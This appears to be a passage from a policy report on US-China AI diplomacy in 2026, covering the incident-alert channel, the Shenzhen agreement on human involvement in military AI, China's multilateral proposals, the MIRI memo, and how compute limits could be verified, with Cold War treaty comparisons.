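Within two weeks of the foreign ministry's rebuff, the two governments were discussing AI risk. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue in New York, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The dialogue was part of their trade talks, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November.

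The official American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead, so the American title does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss systems far more capable than humans.

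Wang Zhiyuan links the agreement to a near miss at sea. That spring, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN reported this on 18 September, two days before the New York talks, citing four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

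If Wang is right, the agreement resembles the hotline of 1963, when two rivals agreed to talk because of a frightening mistake. But the timing is the only evidence that the mistake led to the agreement, and neither government has said that it did. The idea of an AI dialogue also predates CNN's report. According to the Cairo Review essay, it was already under discussion, mainly because of Mythos, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May.

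Both explanations involve national security, so the September agreement offers some support for the view that security fears help rivals to agree. But the agreement demanded little of either state, since an incident channel does not slow any laboratory's work. Wang notes that the US trade representative had ruled chip controls out of the talks, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

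### The follow-up in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next round of talks by saying that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Wang had pointed out in September that the governments also had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

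Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at a summit where Trump spoke against robust AI regulation. Xi called for human control of AI at the summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent reported the main result on television the next day, saying that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety.

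It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue the two countries promised for November. Bessent does not mention one in his account. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the date of the next round. It appeared beside a commentary by Abiri, the law professor who criticised "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

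Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only AI control of nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The word "involved" is also weak, because it would cover the Israeli analysts who reportedly checked Lavender's targets in seconds.

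The rivalry continued throughout. Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the same week, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed export controls among the unresolved disputes. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Cairo Review essay warned about this combination of safety and leadership. On the scale of traction, the two governments have reached the level of official words. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

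### China's multilateral route

China wants partners on AI besides Washington. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

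In July 2025 China also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. It presented the plan at the conference where Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI.

What such an organisation can do will depend on who joins. If its members are mostly countries that buy AI from abroad, it could spread testing standards and help them report incidents. But it could not limit the training of frontier models unless the United States took part, because American companies build many of them. Washington might also see a body based in Shanghai as a way to sell Chinese technology, much as Beijing sees American safety proposals as a way to keep technology from China.

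That suspicion would have some basis, since Chinese writers also combine safety with national advantage. In a commentary after the September summit, China Economic Net urged both countries to keep AI under human control and to give up technology and trade barriers. Easier access to American chips would help Chinese laboratories build stronger models, whether or not it improved safety.

### How much to read into Chinese statements

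The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, argues that Beijing has shown for almost a decade that it is willing to work with other countries on governing AI.

In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

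Seven of the memo's twelve entries record statements or commitments by the Chinese government. The other five come from scholars and their AI safety association, who may influence the government but do not speak for it. The official statements tend to come with conditions. Ding, for example, offered cooperation within the UN framework, where China has many allies and the United States would be one member among many.

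Sceptics can point out that MIRI cites no case in which China enforced a rule against loss of control or gave up something for the sake of an agreement. The statements also fit less hopeful readings. Paul Triolo, for example, thinks Beijing mainly fears falling behind, while Scott Singer and colleagues suspect it wants a seat in international talks. Two months after the memo appeared, Beijing dismissed the call for a slowdown.

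China accepted the dialogue and the incident channel, which supports MIRI's claim that it is willing to engage. The statements do not establish the much stronger claim that China is willing to accept limits. What happened in September did not refute that claim either, since no American government had offered to accept the same limits. An offer with real terms would provide better evidence than more speeches. If Washington proposed to let Chinese experts test an unreleased American model in exchange for the same access, a refusal would support the sceptics, while an acceptance would be hard to dismiss as talk.

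### Checking a rival's promises

A government that limits its own AI for national security reasons will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. How much proof it needs depends on the agreement.

| Agreement | What a rival would need to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Whether the other side reported what it knew | An unreported incident may leave no trace outside the laboratory |
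| Humans in military decisions | Who approved an attack, and whether they could question the AI's advice | The records are secret, and armed forces can change the software quickly |
| Tests before release | Whether developers ran the agreed tests on the model they released | Outsiders can repeat the tests if the weights are public, but otherwise need access |
| Limits on training | Where the chips are and what they are computing | A data centre that trains a model looks much like one that serves customers |

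Limits on training are the most ambitious of these, and researchers have worked out how inspectors might check them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

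Such a system requires each country to trust the chips. China would be unlikely to accept monitoring software written by an American company. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they can still buy because they are trying to build their own. The more they succeed, the less Washington will learn from its own sales records. Export controls may slow Chinese AI, but they also encourage a separate supply of chips that would be harder to monitor.

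Closed political systems add to the difficulty. Inspectors catch some violations, but engineers, reporters and opposition politicians may expose others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 by secretly breaking a limit on training and loses 40 if the rival finds out. It cheats whenever

**gain from cheating > chance that the rival finds out × loss if it does**

The chance of discovery therefore has to be at least 25% to deter the government from cheating. Suppose inspectors would find a given violation 15% of the time. In an open society, a whistleblower or journalist might independently reveal it 20% of the time, which raises the chance of discovery to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, so the government complies. In a closed state, only the inspectors are looking, so the chance stays at 15% and the government cheats.

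So the same treaty would need stricter inspections in the closed state. Beijing would probably call that unequal because, according to Wang Zhiyuan, it insists on reciprocity. Its security ministry would also suspect foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres of spying, possibly correctly in some cases.

The Soviet Union shows that inspection can work in a closed state, and that a treaty without it can be broken in secret. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992.

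The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Missiles are easier to count than AI models, which anyone with the weights can copy in minutes, but the treaty shows that a secretive government will admit inspectors if its leader wants the agreement enough.

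National framing could make an agreement harder to verify by making the United States, the more open side, more secretive too. According to the Cairo Review essay, the voluntary American reviews that began in June use classified tests and confidentiality protections, and laboratories are likely to depend more on secret government work. Engineers in such laboratories would need security clearances and could go to prison for telling a reporter that their employer had broken an agreed limit. China would then have to rely on inspectors in America, as America would in China.
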